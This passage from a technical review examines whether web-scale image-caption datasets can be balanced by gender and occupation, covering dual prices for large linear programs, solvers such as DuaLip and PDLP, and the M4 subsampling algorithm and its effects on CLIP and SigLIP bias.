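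Interior-point methods move through the interior of the allowed set and adjust every item at every step. They usually finish in a few dozen steps, but each step requires solving a system of equations with one row for each limit. To build that system, the solver multiplies each pair of rows in the table and sums the products over all the items. With five limits (four groups and the total K), this takes about 25 billion operations per step. With 203 limits it takes about 41 trillion, or 41 seconds on a machine that performs a trillion operations per second. The arithmetic is manageable, but keeping the table and several working numbers per item in memory is difficult.

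Mehrotra and Celis name the ellipsoid method in their proof. It surrounds the solution with a stretched sphere and shrinks the sphere step by step. Describing this shape in a billion dimensions takes $10^{18}$ numbers, or 8 million terabytes. The method is useful for proving that a fast algorithm exists in principle, but their experiments did not use it.

In a case study for PyTorch, the machine-learning software, LinkedIn's engineers say that simplex and interior-point methods fail on their largest problems because of the computation needed for matrix factorisations, which break a large system of equations into simpler ones, and for the updates that simplex makes after each move. That explanation fits LPs with very many constraints, but the system of equations for balancing has only five or 203 rows, so factorising it takes little computation.

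Timing is also a problem. All three methods return N values, one for each item, and none is final until the solver stops, because a better item further down the table could displace any item chosen so far. When a crawler adds ten million new pictures, the solution has no values for them and the solver has to run again.

### One price for each limit

The LP has a billion variables but very few constraints, and one number per constraint, called a price, describes its solution.

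To see where they come from, suppose that the LP has a floor $L_g$ for each group and must choose K items. As before, $q_{ig}$ is the probability that item $i$ belongs to group $g$. Now remove these limits and replace them with payments. Every place costs $t$, and every expected member of group $g$ earns a bonus $b_g$. The quantity to maximise becomes

$$\sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_g b_g\Bigl(\sum_i q_{ig}x_i - L_g\Bigr) - t\Bigl(\sum_i x_i - K\Bigr).$$

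Collecting the terms for each item gives

$$\sum_i x_i\Bigl(w_i + \sum_g b_g q_{ig} - t\Bigr) + tK - \sum_g b_g L_g.$$

The terms after the first sum are the same for every selection. In the first sum, each item has its own bracket, and no bracket depends on any other item. The best choice is therefore to accept item $i$ exactly when

$$w_i + \sum_g b_g q_{ig} > t.$$

The rule accepts an item if its utility plus its group adjustments exceeds a threshold. A ceiling contributes a negative adjustment, and a limit that makes no difference contributes zero.

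The twelve blue and red items from the earlier example illustrate the rule. The selection had to contain three items, with one or two of each colour. Here the threshold is 7.5 and red items get a bonus of 2.

| Item | Utility | Bonus | Adjusted score | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 9 | 0 | 9 | Yes |
| Blue | 8 | 0 | 8 | Yes |
| Blue | 7 | 0 | 7 | No |
| Red | 6 | 2 | 8 | Yes |

The remaining items all have adjusted scores below 7.5. The rule picks the blue 9, the blue 8 and the red 6, which is the best selection found earlier, with a total of 23.

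We can also use the prices to prove that no valid selection is better. The three highest adjusted scores add up to 25, so no three items can have a higher adjusted total. Any valid selection has at least one red item, so at least 2 points of its adjusted total are bonus, and its real total is at most 25 - 2 = 23.

LP duality guarantees that prices with this property exist whenever the LP has a solution. Only items exactly at the threshold can have fractional values. If quality scores are coarse, millions of items may tie at the threshold, and a designer can choose among them at random.

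When group labels are certain, the rule amounts to a separate cut-off for each group, here 7.5 for blue and 5.5 for red. When they are uncertain, the bonus is proportional to the probability of being in the group, so an item with a 60% chance of being red gets 1.2 points instead of 2. Applying the rule to an item takes only that item's data, so any number of machines can do it at once, even for pictures that arrive after the cut-off and bonus are set.

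### How to find the prices

A program can start by guessing the threshold and each group's bonus, then apply the rule to every item and count the items selected. If a group falls short of its floor, the program raises that group's bonus. If too many items are selected, it raises the threshold. Then it makes another pass through the data. The items can stay spread over many machines, each of which sends back one total per limit. For the four-group LP, a pass reads 40 GB, but each machine sends only five numbers.

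The counts can jump, however, because a tiny change in a price may flip a million items with nearly equal scores. Basu, Ghoting and colleagues (2020), in *ECLIPSE*, smooth out these jumps by adding a small penalty to the LP, $\frac{\gamma}{2}x_i^2$ for each item. With the penalty, the best value for an item is

$$x_i = \frac{w_i + \sum_g b_g q_{ig} - t}{\gamma},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, an item whose adjusted score is 0.05 above the threshold gets a value of 0.5, and one that is 0.1 or more above it gets 1. The totals now change gradually as the prices move, so a program can tell how far to adjust them. The penalty need not distort the answer. Basu and colleagues rely on a result from 1979 that, below some positive value of $\gamma$, the solution of the smoothed problem also solves the original LP.

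A very small $\gamma$ slows progress. In *DuaLip-GPU Technical Report*, Dexter, Rahmattalabi and colleagues (2026) start with a larger value and gradually reduce it. In one test, they halved it every 25 steps, from 0.16 to 0.01, and got closer to the solution in fewer steps than with a fixed value.

### Solvers built for very large problems

Basu and colleagues built ECLIPSE at LinkedIn for decisions such as which members to suggest to one another as contacts. Each pair of members is a variable, which gives about a trillion variables. The LP maximises the value of the suggestions while keeping the total number of invitations above a floor and limiting how many each member receives. Using Spark, software that spreads a computation over many machines, they solved a problem of this size within 12 hours with up to 800 worker processes. The survey *First-Order Methods for Linear Programming* (2024)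 notes that ECLIPSE suits LPs with far fewer limits than variables, as in the balancing problem.

Each pair of members counts towards at most two limits, the total and the receiving member's own, so the trillion-variable problem has up to two trillion non-zero coefficients. The LP with 100 labels has at most about 203 billion. The balancing problem therefore has fewer variables and fewer coefficients than one LinkedIn solved four years before Alabdulmohsin and colleagues called such LPs prohibitive.

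LinkedIn developed this approach into a reusable solver, DuaLip. The first version, based on *Efficient Vertex-Oriented Polytopic Projection for Web-scale Applications* (2021), also ran on Spark. Dexter and colleagues rewrote it for GPUs. They tested it on synthetic data because few real datasets of this kind are public. The test problems matched up to 100 million users with 10,000 items. Each user was eligible for about ten items, which makes a billion coefficients. One step took 3.3 seconds on Spark and 0.27 seconds on four GPUs. The GPUs exchange only the prices and the totals for each limit, so adding more creates little overhead, and four were 3.86 times as fast as one.

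Adding a single limit on the total number of matches required extensive changes to the Spark code, although the mathematics is trivial. In the GPU version, an engineer can add such a limit with a small local change. This improvement matters for balancing because selecting exactly K items requires a limit of the same form.

*Large-Scale Regularized Matching on GPU Clusters* reports that DuaLip completed runs of 60,000 steps within two hours on problems with up to a billion coefficients. Doubling the problem size multiplied the run time on eight GPUs by 1.9, and doubling the number of GPUs from four to eight cut the run time almost in half.

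PDLP, part of Google's free OR-Tools library, accepts LPs of any shape. It alternates between adjusting the items' values and adjusting the prices, and each step only multiplies the table by a list of numbers, with no factorisation. *PDLP* (2025) tests it on eleven problems with between 125 million and 6.3 billion non-zero coefficients. On one machine, PDLP solved eight of them to within 1% of the best total, in at most six days each. Gurobi's interior-point method solved three and exceeded the 1 TB memory limit on the other eight, so the worry about general-purpose solvers is justified. Several GPU versions have followed. The most recent, *H-PDLP* (2026), combines similar steps with a reformulation that can also detect when an LP has no solution, for example because its floors contradict one another.

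| Solver | Problem size | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE, 2020 | 1 trillion variables | Up to 800 Spark workers | Within 12 hours |
| PDLP, 2025 | 125 million to 6.3 billion coefficients | One machine | Up to 6 days, for 8 of 11 problems |
| DuaLip on GPUs, March 2026 | 1 billion coefficients | 4 GPUs | 0.27 seconds per step |
| DuaLip on GPUs, June 2026 | Up to 1 billion coefficients | GPU cluster | Within 2 hours |

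None of these tests involved balancing a training set, so the running time for that has to be estimated. Suppose eight GPUs need two hours for a billion coefficients and the time grows in proportion to size. The four-group LP, with five billion coefficients, would then take about 10 hours. The LP with 100 labels would take about 17 days if the solver treated every number in the table as non-zero. But a picture with three of the labels has only nine non-zero coefficients: six for associations, two for the groups' shares and one for the total. If that is typical, the time falls to about 18 hours. These estimates are probably too high, because the solver has to find only five prices for the first LP and 203 for the second, compared with 10,000 in the tests by Dexter and colleagues.

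A solve that takes one night would be minor compared with training, and many training runs can share its result. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 models, each on 64 of Google's TPU v2 chips, typically for 1.3 days.

### Prices from a small sample

Reading the whole pool thousands of times may be unnecessary. *A Parallelizable Acceleration Framework for Packing Linear Programs* (London, Vardi and colleagues, 2018) solves the LP on a random sample of the variables, with the limits scaled down to match, then uses the dual values from that solution to accept or reject each variable in the full problem. On randomly generated problems, this made Gurobi more than 150 times as fast and lost less than 4% of the best total.

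A 1% sample of a billion items has 10 million items. With four groups, its table takes 400 MB, which fits on a laptop. Suppose the full selection should contain 100 million items, 25 million from each group. About 250,000 of the selected items from each group would then be in the sample. A count of that size varies by chance by about 500, or 0.2%, so the dual values computed from the sample would typically select within about 50,000 of the 25 million items needed from each group.

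London and colleagues prove a much weaker guarantee. Let $m$ be the number of limits, $f$ the fraction sampled and $B$ the smallest limit. With an exact solver, the method keeps the full selection within all the limits, with probability at least $1 - 1/N$, and loses at most a fraction

$$3\sqrt{\frac{6(m+2)\ln N}{f B}}$$

of the best total. For the example, with $m = 5$ and $B$ equal to 25 million, this is 18% for a 1% sample and 6% for a 10% sample. The experiments did better than the theory requires, even on problems that did not meet its conditions. The guarantee covers ceilings only, but when exactly K items must be chosen, a floor of $L_g$ for one group is the same as a ceiling of $K - L_g$ for everyone else.

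Sampling is least reliable for small groups. If one group's ceiling is 10,000 items, a 1% sample contains only about 100 of the group's selected items, that count varies by about 10% by chance, and the formula gives no guarantee. Balancing 100 labels will often involve groups this small, such as women with a rare occupation. A designer could sample these groups more heavily or correct their dual prices with a few passes through the full pool.

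The sample also has to be random. Web crawlers often collect many pictures from one site before moving to the next, so the first ten million items in a file may be very different from the rest. Prices computed on an old crawl can miss the targets on a new one if the mix of pictures has changed.

### Which version of the claim survives

The claim that linear programming is impractical at internet scale is reasonable for the code Mehrotra and Celis published. Loading a billion items into the tools they used and waiting for a list of decisions would be impractical, especially with hundreds of limits. But the claim is wrong about linear programming in general. A linear program with few limits can be solved by finding a short list of weights, one for each limit, and by 2020 solvers that exploit this had handled a trillion variables.

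A stronger objection from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues is that earlier methods dealt with the groups' shares of a dataset and ignored associations. That is true of Mehrotra and Celis's method, but only because of the limits they chose, and an LP can include limits on associations too. An LP can also handle contradictory limits the way Alabdulmohsin and colleagues do, by penalizing violations. This takes one extra variable per limit, or 404 in their setting if upper and lower limits count separately.

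Their own algorithm also keeps a dual variable for every limit, but it updates these variables after each example, so it needs neither the full table nor a separate sample.

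## Can web-scale training data be balanced one example at a time?

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues propose an algorithm called Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4) as an alternative to solving a linear program over the whole pool. As M4 processes each captioned image, it sets the probability of keeping that image in the training set. They also train models on the balanced data to see how much of the improvement carries over.

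### How a model picks up associations from captions

The main experiments use contrastive language-image pretraining, the method behind CLIP. The model has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of 384 or 768 numbers. Training shows the model 16,384 image-caption pairs at a time and rewards it for giving each image a higher similarity to its own caption than to the others. If $l_k$ is the similarity between an image and caption $k$, the model gives that caption the probability

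$$\frac{e^{l_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{l_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is a number that the model learns along with everything else. A small $T$ makes small differences count. With $T = 0.01$, a caption whose similarity is 0.01 higher gets 2.7 times the probability.

This procedure does not restrict which clues the model uses. If most captions containing "pilot" come with pictures of men, a male face helps to find the right caption, and the model learns to rely on it. After training, users can label a picture with the closest match from any set of phrases they choose, which is called zero-shot classification, so these associations turn up in uses that nobody planned for.

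### Equal shares can hide a skewed occupation

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues define two kinds of bias in a dataset. Representation bias is the largest gap between any group's share of the data and its target share. Association bias compares how often a label appears inside and outside a group, and takes the largest difference over all groups and labels:

$$\max_{g,r}\ \bigl|\Pr(\text{label } r \mid \text{in group } g) - \Pr(\text{label } r \mid \text{not in group } g)\bigr|.$$

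Take 1,000 pictures of people, with a target of 50% for each gender.

| | Pilots | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| Men | 80 | 420 | 500 |

Exactly half of the pictures are of women, so representation bias is 0. But 16% of the men and 4% of the women are pilots, so association bias is 0.12. The dataset would satisfy a floor and a ceiling on gender alone, even though it has four male pilots for every female one.

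Association bias depends on how common the label is. If pilots were ten times rarer, with 8 men and 2 women, the ratio would still be four to one, but association bias would fall to 0.012. Most occupations are rare in a web crawl, so a dataset can have low association bias even when many occupations have lopsided gender ratios.

### Which pictures to drop

M4 gives each example $i$ a weight $q_i$. When engineers use the weights for subsampling, $q_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and is the probability of keeping the example. As in the previous section, $s_{ig}$ and $y_{ir}$ record whether the example belongs to group $g$ and has label $r$, and $\pi_g$ is the group's target share. The limits are

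$$\Bigl|\operatorname{mean}_i\, q_i (s_{ig} - \pi_g)\, y_{ir}\Bigr| \le \epsilon_D, \qquad \Bigl|\operatorname{mean}_i\, q_i (s_{ig} - \pi_g)\Bigr| \le \epsilon_R$$

for every group and label, with small tolerances $\epsilon_D$ and $\epsilon_R$.

In the example, we can balance the pilots by keeping all 20 women and 20 of the 80 men. That leaves 440 men and 500 women overall, so we also have to remove 60 women who are not pilots. We keep 880 of the 1,000 pictures, 440 of each gender, with 20 pilots in each group. No selection that meets both limits exactly can keep more, because there are only 20 female pilots to match with male ones.

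The tolerance can be too loose for rare labels. With a 50% target, each picture of a pilot adds or subtracts at most 0.5. If $\epsilon_D$ is 0.001, an occupation that appears in fewer than 0.2% of the pictures can be entirely male and still satisfy its limit.

Many sets of weights may meet the limits, and M4 chooses among them by solving

$$\min_q\ \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{mean}_i\, u_i (q_i - \eta)^2 + V \times (\text{total violation of the limits}),$$

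with the average weight fixed at $\eta$ and no weight below 0 or above a maximum $Q$. The first term keeps every weight close to the average, so the algorithm changes the data as little as it can. The second is a soft penalty that lets the algorithm break contradictory limits at a cost of $V$ per unit.

In top-K selection, a high utility $u_i$ made an item more likely to be chosen. In M4, it makes the item's weight harder to move away from $\eta$ in either direction, so a sharp, well-captioned picture of a male pilot loses less weight than a poor one. Pictures that don't affect any limit get similar weights whatever their quality, especially when utilities vary little, so M4 does not pick out the best examples.

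### The update for each picture

M4 keeps one price $v_j$ for each limit, counting the upper and lower sides separately, and one more number, $\mu$, that controls how much data survives overall. For each picture it takes three steps:

1. Work out the picture's contribution $a_j$ to each limit. For the limit against too many men among pilots, a male pilot contributes 0.5, a female pilot contributes -0.5 and any other picture contributes nothing, leaving aside the small tolerance.
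2. Compute the weight
$$q = \eta - \frac{\sum_j v_j a_j + \mu}{u},$$
and cut it off at 0 and $Q$.
3. Add $\tau \frac{q}{\eta} a_j$ to each price and $\tau\left(\frac{q}{\eta} - 1\right)$ to $\mu$, where $\tau$ is a small step size. Each price must stay between 0 and $V$.

Suppose $\eta$ is 0.88, every utility is 1, the step size is 0.01, and all the prices start at 0, so every picture starts with a weight of 0.88. Each male pilot raises the price against male pilots by 0.005, and each female pilot lowers it by the same amount. With four men to every woman, the price climbs. When it reaches 1.26, a male pilot has a weight of $0.88 - 0.63 = 0.25$, and the cut-off reduces a female pilot's weight from 1.51 to 1. Four men at 0.25 now count as much as one woman at 1, so the price stops drifting. In a full run, the other prices also move, which changes these figures.

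The cap of $V$ makes the penalty soft. If no set of weights can satisfy a limit, the penalty rate for that limit rises to $V$ and stays there, and some of the bias remains.

With two groups and 100 labels, the 404 prices and $\mu$ take about 3 KB. This doesn't grow with the dataset, because an image's weight depends only on its own labels and the current prices. The labelling work does grow, since a classifier has to process every image before M4 can use it.

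### How many pictures before the prices settle?

The first pictures in a run get the wrong weights, because the prices are still moving. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prove that after $t$ examples with $p$ groups and $c$ labels, the gap between the best prices so far and the ideal ones, measured by the dual objective, is at most a constant times

$$\left(\frac{Q\,p\,c}{\eta}\right)^2 \frac{\log t}{\sqrt{t}}.$$

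*CLIP the Bias* concludes that M4 needs at most about $(Qpc/\eta)^4$ examples, which it describes as fast because $p$ and $c$ are usually small. But the bound grows with the fourth power of $p$ and $c$, so they have to be very small. With $Q = 1$ and $\eta = 0.9$, the bound is about 4 million examples for two groups and 20 labels. For two groups and 100 labels, it is about 2.4 billion, more than the one billion pairs used to train each of the paper's main models.

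The bound is much looser than necessary. The proof depends on the squared length of the list of contributions $a$. This list has $2p(c+1)$ entries, none much larger than 1, so its squared length is at most about $2p(c+1)$, but the proof uses the square of that number. Correcting this step replaces $(pc)^4$ with $(pc)^2$.

| Groups and labels | Published bound | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 groups, 20 labels | 3.9 million | 2,400 |
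| 2 groups, 100 labels | 2.4 billion | 61,000 |

All four figures omit constants, including the size of the ideal prices and the required accuracy. Ten times the accuracy takes about a hundred times as many examples. Even so, the corrected figures are well below the size of a billion-pair dataset, and the claim of fast convergence is sounder than it looks from the published proof.

### Finding gender and occupation on the web

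The training pairs came from WebLI, Google's collection of images and captions from the public web, and the main runs used an English-only part of it. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used a classifier to infer perceived gender and occupation from each image, and separately inferred them from its caption by matching words. Either source can miss something. In one example, the caption reads "female judge sentencing", which gives information the image classifier missed. In another, the caption describes a male doctor but the classifier labels the person a woman.

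The simplest way to combine the two sources is to count an attribute as present if it appears in either one, but this can hide a bias. In the paper's illustration with eight examples, the image labels show four women, two of whom have the occupation, and four men, none of whom do. The captions assign the occupation to one of the women and two of the men. After merging, two of the four women and two of the four men have the occupation, so the bias seems to be gone. But the image network is still trained on images in which only women have the occupation. M4 therefore treats image labels and caption labels as separate attributes and removes the correlation for every combination.

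This turns two genders into four attributes and each occupation into two labels, so $pc$ quadruples. The published bound therefore grows by a factor of 256 and the corrected one by a factor of 16.

The team made two balanced versions of the data. One balanced gender and removed its correlation with occupations. The other also removed its correlation with 42 proxies suggested by a language model, mostly objects that might link gender to an occupation, such as briefcases, tools, helmets and sewing. Balancing dropped about 10% of the examples, because 90% was the highest subsampling rate that still met the limits.

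### What balanced data did to the models

The team trained more than 150 models, varying model size, embedding length, the amount of data and the order in which the models saw balanced and original data. They ran each setting three times with different random seeds.

To measure representation bias in a model, they took 8,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of mostly objects and animals, and asked the model to choose between "man" and "woman" for each. A picture of a car contains no evidence either way, so a neutral model should favour neither. Models trained on the original data leaned towards men. More training data did not help, but balancing the data reduced the lean. The measure averages over pictures, so a biased model that assigned cars to men and flowers to women could still score close to zero.

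To measure association bias, the team used pictures of men and women from two collections of faces, FairFace and UTKFace, and from MIAP, a collection of everyday scenes. They compared how strongly the model matched each occupation to the men and to the women. This bias grew the longer models trained on the original data, and balanced data reduced it.

A model could also become less biased by losing the ability to tell men from women, which would make it useless for captions about a father or a mother. To check for this, the team asked the models to label gender in the same three collections and found no statistically significant difference between the versions.

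### Why late fine-tuning fixes only one kind of bias

Training on the original data and then finishing on balanced data would be convenient. To test this, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained some models in two stages, switching datasets after 10% or 90% of the run.

Representation bias depended almost entirely on the last dataset the model trained on, even when that dataset made up only a tenth of the training. Association bias changed gradually with the total time the model trained on balanced data, and whether that data came first or last made little difference.

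The paper reports this pattern without testing its cause, but a plausible explanation is that the final stage contains much more evidence for correcting representation bias than for correcting individual associations. Representation bias is one overall tilt towards men or women, so every picture of a person affects it. In one test of the algorithm, men and women each appeared in about 12% of the balanced pictures. At that rate, the last tenth of a billion-pair run contains about 24 million pictures that can correct the tilt. Association bias consists of many separate links. An occupation that appears once in 100,000 pictures appears only about 1,000 times in the last tenth, after about 9,000 appearances in the original data.

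Conversely, a model trained on balanced data and then fine-tuned on ordinary web data would probably regain most of its representation bias. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore recommend using balanced data from the start.

### Why proxies help one bias and hurt the other

Even when gender is balanced within each occupation, a model can learn to link the two indirectly. A cockpit looks like a machine, so if pictures of machines elsewhere in the data mostly include men, the model may link pilots to men even when half of the pilots are women. Removing the correlation between gender and machines prevents this indirect link.

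The proxies reduced representation bias, particularly in models with longer lists of numbers and more training data. This makes sense because the test used pictures of things, many of them similar to the proxies. But the proxies made association bias worse than balancing on occupations alone. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think this is probably because the limits compete. When the algorithm cannot satisfy all of them, it spreads the violation among them, so with 42 extra labels it balances the occupations less closely.

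Their appendix also notes that the causal argument for proxies works only if the list covers every relevant proxy, and that balancing an incomplete list can strengthen the remaining indirect routes.

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) studied such failures under controlled conditions in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*. They trained a network to classify handwritten digits as small or large, and added to each picture a patch of red or blue noise whose colour was strongly correlated with the correct answer. They then tested the network on pictures where the colour was random.

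| Training data | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Colour correlated with the answer | 72% | 38% |
| Balanced | 88% | 84% |
| Balanced on colour, but a second clue also correlated | 65% | 56% |
| Balanced, but colour depended on the answer too | 67% | 0% |

Balancing worked very well in the simplest case. In the third row, the second clue was a green cross whose position was also correlated with the answer, and leaving it unbalanced undid much of the benefit. The proxies are meant to solve this problem. In the last row, the colour of the noise came partly from the answer itself, so there was no separate clue to remove.

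In a fifth test, on whether readers found Amazon reviews helpful, balancing made the model more consistent across groups but cut its accuracy on the training distribution from 66% to 57%. Schrouff and colleagues conclude that anyone balancing data needs to know how the clues, the labels and the unwanted attribute cause one another. Working out those causes is feasible for images of digits with a coloured patch, but very hard for a billion web pages.

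### Why classification improved and retrieval got worse

On average, balancing also made the models better at classifying images and worse at retrieval, which means finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. Both effects were statistically significant.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues traced these changes in performance to the number of people left in the data. Most properties of the dataset, such as caption length and word frequency, hardly changed, but the label "adult" became about 25% less common. ImageNet has few pictures of people, so a model trained on more objects and fewer people does better on it. COCO, a standard retrieval test, has people in about 40% of its captions. That figure is slightly too high because it relies on keywords that also match captions about animals, including the paper's own examples of a cat that "grooms itself" and a mother elephant.

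To check the explanation, the team dropped pictures of people at random, without balancing. Classification improved and retrieval fell, as they had with balancing. The loss in retrieval therefore comes from having fewer people in the data, not from balancing men and women. In another test, the team kept the examples but replaced words such as "female" and "gentlemen" with neutral ones, which largely avoided the change in quality.

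The way the limits are defined probably explains part of the drop. In the same test of the algorithm, the targets were 12% men and 12% women among all pictures, since most pictures show nobody. For "pilot" to be uncorrelated with both groups, only 12% of the pictures labelled "pilot" could show a man and 12% a woman, although nearly every picture of a pilot shows somebody. The limit therefore works against pictures of working people of either gender, even if the pilots are split evenly between men and women.

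The loss disappeared in a later experiment. The team first removed pairs whose image and caption matched poorly, a quality filter that itself affects who stays in the data. They then trained SigLIP, which makes a separate yes-or-no decision on each image-caption pair instead of comparing captions with each other, on 10 billion examples, once without balancing and once with balancing that included the proxies. To measure association bias, they showed the model one man and one woman and asked which of them had a given occupation. The table gives the gap between the two genders, in percentage points, for the most biased occupation.

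| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A gap of 38.8 means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time. After balancing, it did so 65% of the time. Balancing removed between 12% and 28% of the bias.

Quality rose slightly on all six measures. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet went from 77.0% to 77.5%, and a correct COCO caption appeared among the model's first five choices for 87.1% of images, up from 86.0%. The results have no margins of error, so the safest reading is that balancing did no harm. The filter, the architecture and the length of training all changed together, so it is unclear which of them removed the earlier loss.

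Balancing has limits in smaller tests too. On American census records, a model predicted high incomes for men and women at rates 18.6 percentage points apart. Balancing the data with M4 cut the gap to 9.1 points and raised the error rate from 14.5% to 15.6%. Three methods that act during or after training cut the gap to 1 point or less, with error rates between 16.4% and 19.9%. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues judge balancing to be "impactful but insufficient" for fair behaviour in later uses and recommend combining it with such methods.

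### Does weighting matter in a large model?

Byrd and Lipton questioned in 2019 whether reweighting has any effect on very large networks. A network with enough parameters can fit every training example perfectly. Once it does, each example's error is zero, and multiplying zero by any weight still gives zero. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists the same problem as one of the two main obstacles to wider use of reweighting.

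Alabdulmohsin and colleagues reply that models like CLIP never come close to fitting all their training data, because they train on billions of examples and see each one only a few times.

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) supports this reply with an experiment on a small network, trained on 100 examples each of two handwritten digits and 10 each of two others. Under ordinary training, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With the loss weighted towards the rare digits, it made balanced progress on all four digits by step 70.

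They explain this with a simplified model in which the time needed to learn each distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the data. If common classes have ten times as many examples, distinctions between rare classes are about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, times weaker and take 3.2 times as long to learn. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of each class's frequency make the model learn all distinctions at roughly the same speed. At the end of training, the weighted and unweighted versions of the model are identical, as expected from Byrd and Lipton's argument. The experiment used 220 images, so it demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't measure how large the effect is in CLIP.

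M4 also partly avoids the problem because it used the weights for subsampling. If training keeps all 80 male pilots and only gives them less weight, a large enough network can still fit every one. Pictures dropped from the dataset can't influence the network. But subsampling loses data. In the pilot example, it discarded 120 pictures, while reweighting would keep all 1,000, with a weight of 2.5 for each female pilot, 0.625 for each male pilot and close to 1 for everyone else.

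The evidence is mixed on whether it works better to drop examples from the majority group or give the minority more weight. According to the review of earlier work in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), dropping majority examples can give large models a low error on the minority, while reweighting does not. But a later comparison found the two methods competitive on common benchmarks. The same review cites a 2024 finding that fine-tuning a pretrained model on a small balanced dataset makes it more robust than fine-tuning on a large unbalanced one. This seems to conflict with M4's results on late fine-tuning, perhaps because such studies usually correct one clue for one task, whereas M4 is meant to correct gender associations for every occupation at once.

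### M4 in a released model

Google DeepMind used M4's filters to train SigLIP 2, a family of models that anyone can download. Several people worked on both projects. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) describe training on 40 billion examples from the multilingual version of WebLI, with 90% of the pairs from English pages. The table shows representation bias, where 0 means that the model has no gender preference for random objects and 50 means that it always chooses the same gender.

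| Model (parameters in the image network) | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B (86 million) | 35.6 | 19.4 |
| L (303 million) | 35.5 | 7.3 |
| So400m (400 million) | 33.3 | 7.4 |

The original L model chose "man" for more than 85% of random images, and the new one prefers one gender about 57% of the time. This is the largest test of M4 among these studies and shows that the method can run at the scale it was designed for.

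The comparison does not isolate the effect of balancing, because SigLIP 2 also added captioning and other training objectives and changed the mix of languages. The change in languages is unlikely to explain the lower bias, since an earlier multilingual SigLIP without the filters had a bias of 37.3, compared with 7.2 for a SigLIP 2 model of the same type.

The B models improved least, and only they went through an extra training stage of 4 billion examples, in which a larger model selected the pictures. In M4's experiments, a model's representation bias reflected the data it saw last. If the selected pictures were less balanced than the rest, that would explain the smaller improvement, though the models' size may also matter. Tschannen and colleagues do not test this.

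They report no figure for association bias either, although the filters target it. M4's experiments suggest that this is the harder of the two to remove. A related measure, the gap in accuracy between household pictures from rich and poor homes, fell only from 32.0 to 31.1 points for the L model, but there is no reason to expect gender balancing to change it.

### How much of a model's bias comes from its data?

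M4 can only remove bias that the model learned from the pairings M4 balances. Girrbach and colleagues measured how much such bias there might be in LAION-400M, using the gender labels described in the section on uncertain groups. For 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they counted how often pictures captioned with that word showed women. They then compared the counts with the gender associations of CLIP models trained on the collection, and with the pictures the image generator Stable Diffusion produced for each category.

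A straight line through the counts explained 60% to 70% of the variation in the models' gender bias, and fitting curves instead added only one to three percentage points. The researchers suggest that much of the rest comes from indirect links, where a word rarely appears with a gender but often appears with another word that is commonly paired with that gender. Proxies are meant to block these same links.

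This is good evidence for M4's premise that skewed data leads to skewed models, but it does not mean that balancing would remove 60% to 70% of the bias. The team analysed existing models without retraining any on altered data, and explaining variation between categories is different from removing bias. In the SigLIP experiment, which did change the data, the worst occupation's gap shrank by less than 30%.

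The audit also found associations that M4's main experiments did not address, because they balanced only perceived gender. In LAION-400M, people the classifier labelled Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related captions about three times as often as expected from their share of the collection, and people labelled Black about one and a half times as often. M4 can handle any number of overlapping groups if they are labelled, but the race labels are much less reliable than the gender labels. Results on how race associations pass from the data to the models were inconclusive because too few captions paired the categories with people who were not White.

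*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 public models on tasks where a misleading clue can cause mistakes. The tasks included recognising hair colour in pictures of celebrities, where few blond people are men, and recognising types of car against misleading backgrounds and next to misleading objects. The number of parameters correlated well with general accuracy (0.68) but hardly at all with accuracy on the worst group of cars (0.05). Training set size correlated with both, at 0.59 and 0.41 respectively. These are correlations across models that differ in many ways, but they are consistent with M4's approach of changing the data instead of waiting for larger models.

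They also show that a correction can be narrow. The largest SigLIP 2 model scored 73.6% on the worst group of cars, while a smaller model from the original SigLIP family scored 86.4%. The two models differ in more than their data, so the filters may have nothing to do with the drop. But removing links between gender and occupation doesn't protect a model against links between cars and backgrounds, and each new kind of association needs its own labels and limits.

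Other researchers correct the finished model instead of changing its training data. Zhao and colleagues look for gender in the lists of numbers that a trained model produces, and argue that it occupies several directions rather than a single coordinate. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) replaces repeated training with a direct formula. Such corrections suit people who download a model and cannot afford to train one on a billion pairs. Only people who control the data before training begins can use M4.

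## Do quality filters for training data repeat the problem?

Before developers can balance a dataset, they have to cut billions of crawled examples down to a set worth training on. The standard method is to score every example with a model, drop the low scorers and remove near-duplicates. Dropping the low scorers is top-K selection, where the quality score is the utility and K may be in the billions.

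One example is DataComp, a public benchmark for choosing image-text training data. Its organisers collected pictures from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with their alt-text, the descriptions that pages supply for people who cannot see the pictures. Some cleaning left 12.8 billion pairs. Their main filter uses OpenAI's CLIP to measure how similar each picture is to its text, and keeps the top 30%. LAION-400M used the same score with a fixed cut-off of 0.3, so the counts by Girrbach and colleagues in earlier sections describe pairs that had passed this kind of filter.

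The filter is useful for removing captions such as "IMG_2041", which don't describe the picture and get a low CLIP score. But the score also depends on how well CLIP handles the caption's language and the picture's subject, and OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions.

### What one cut-off does to a pool of pictures

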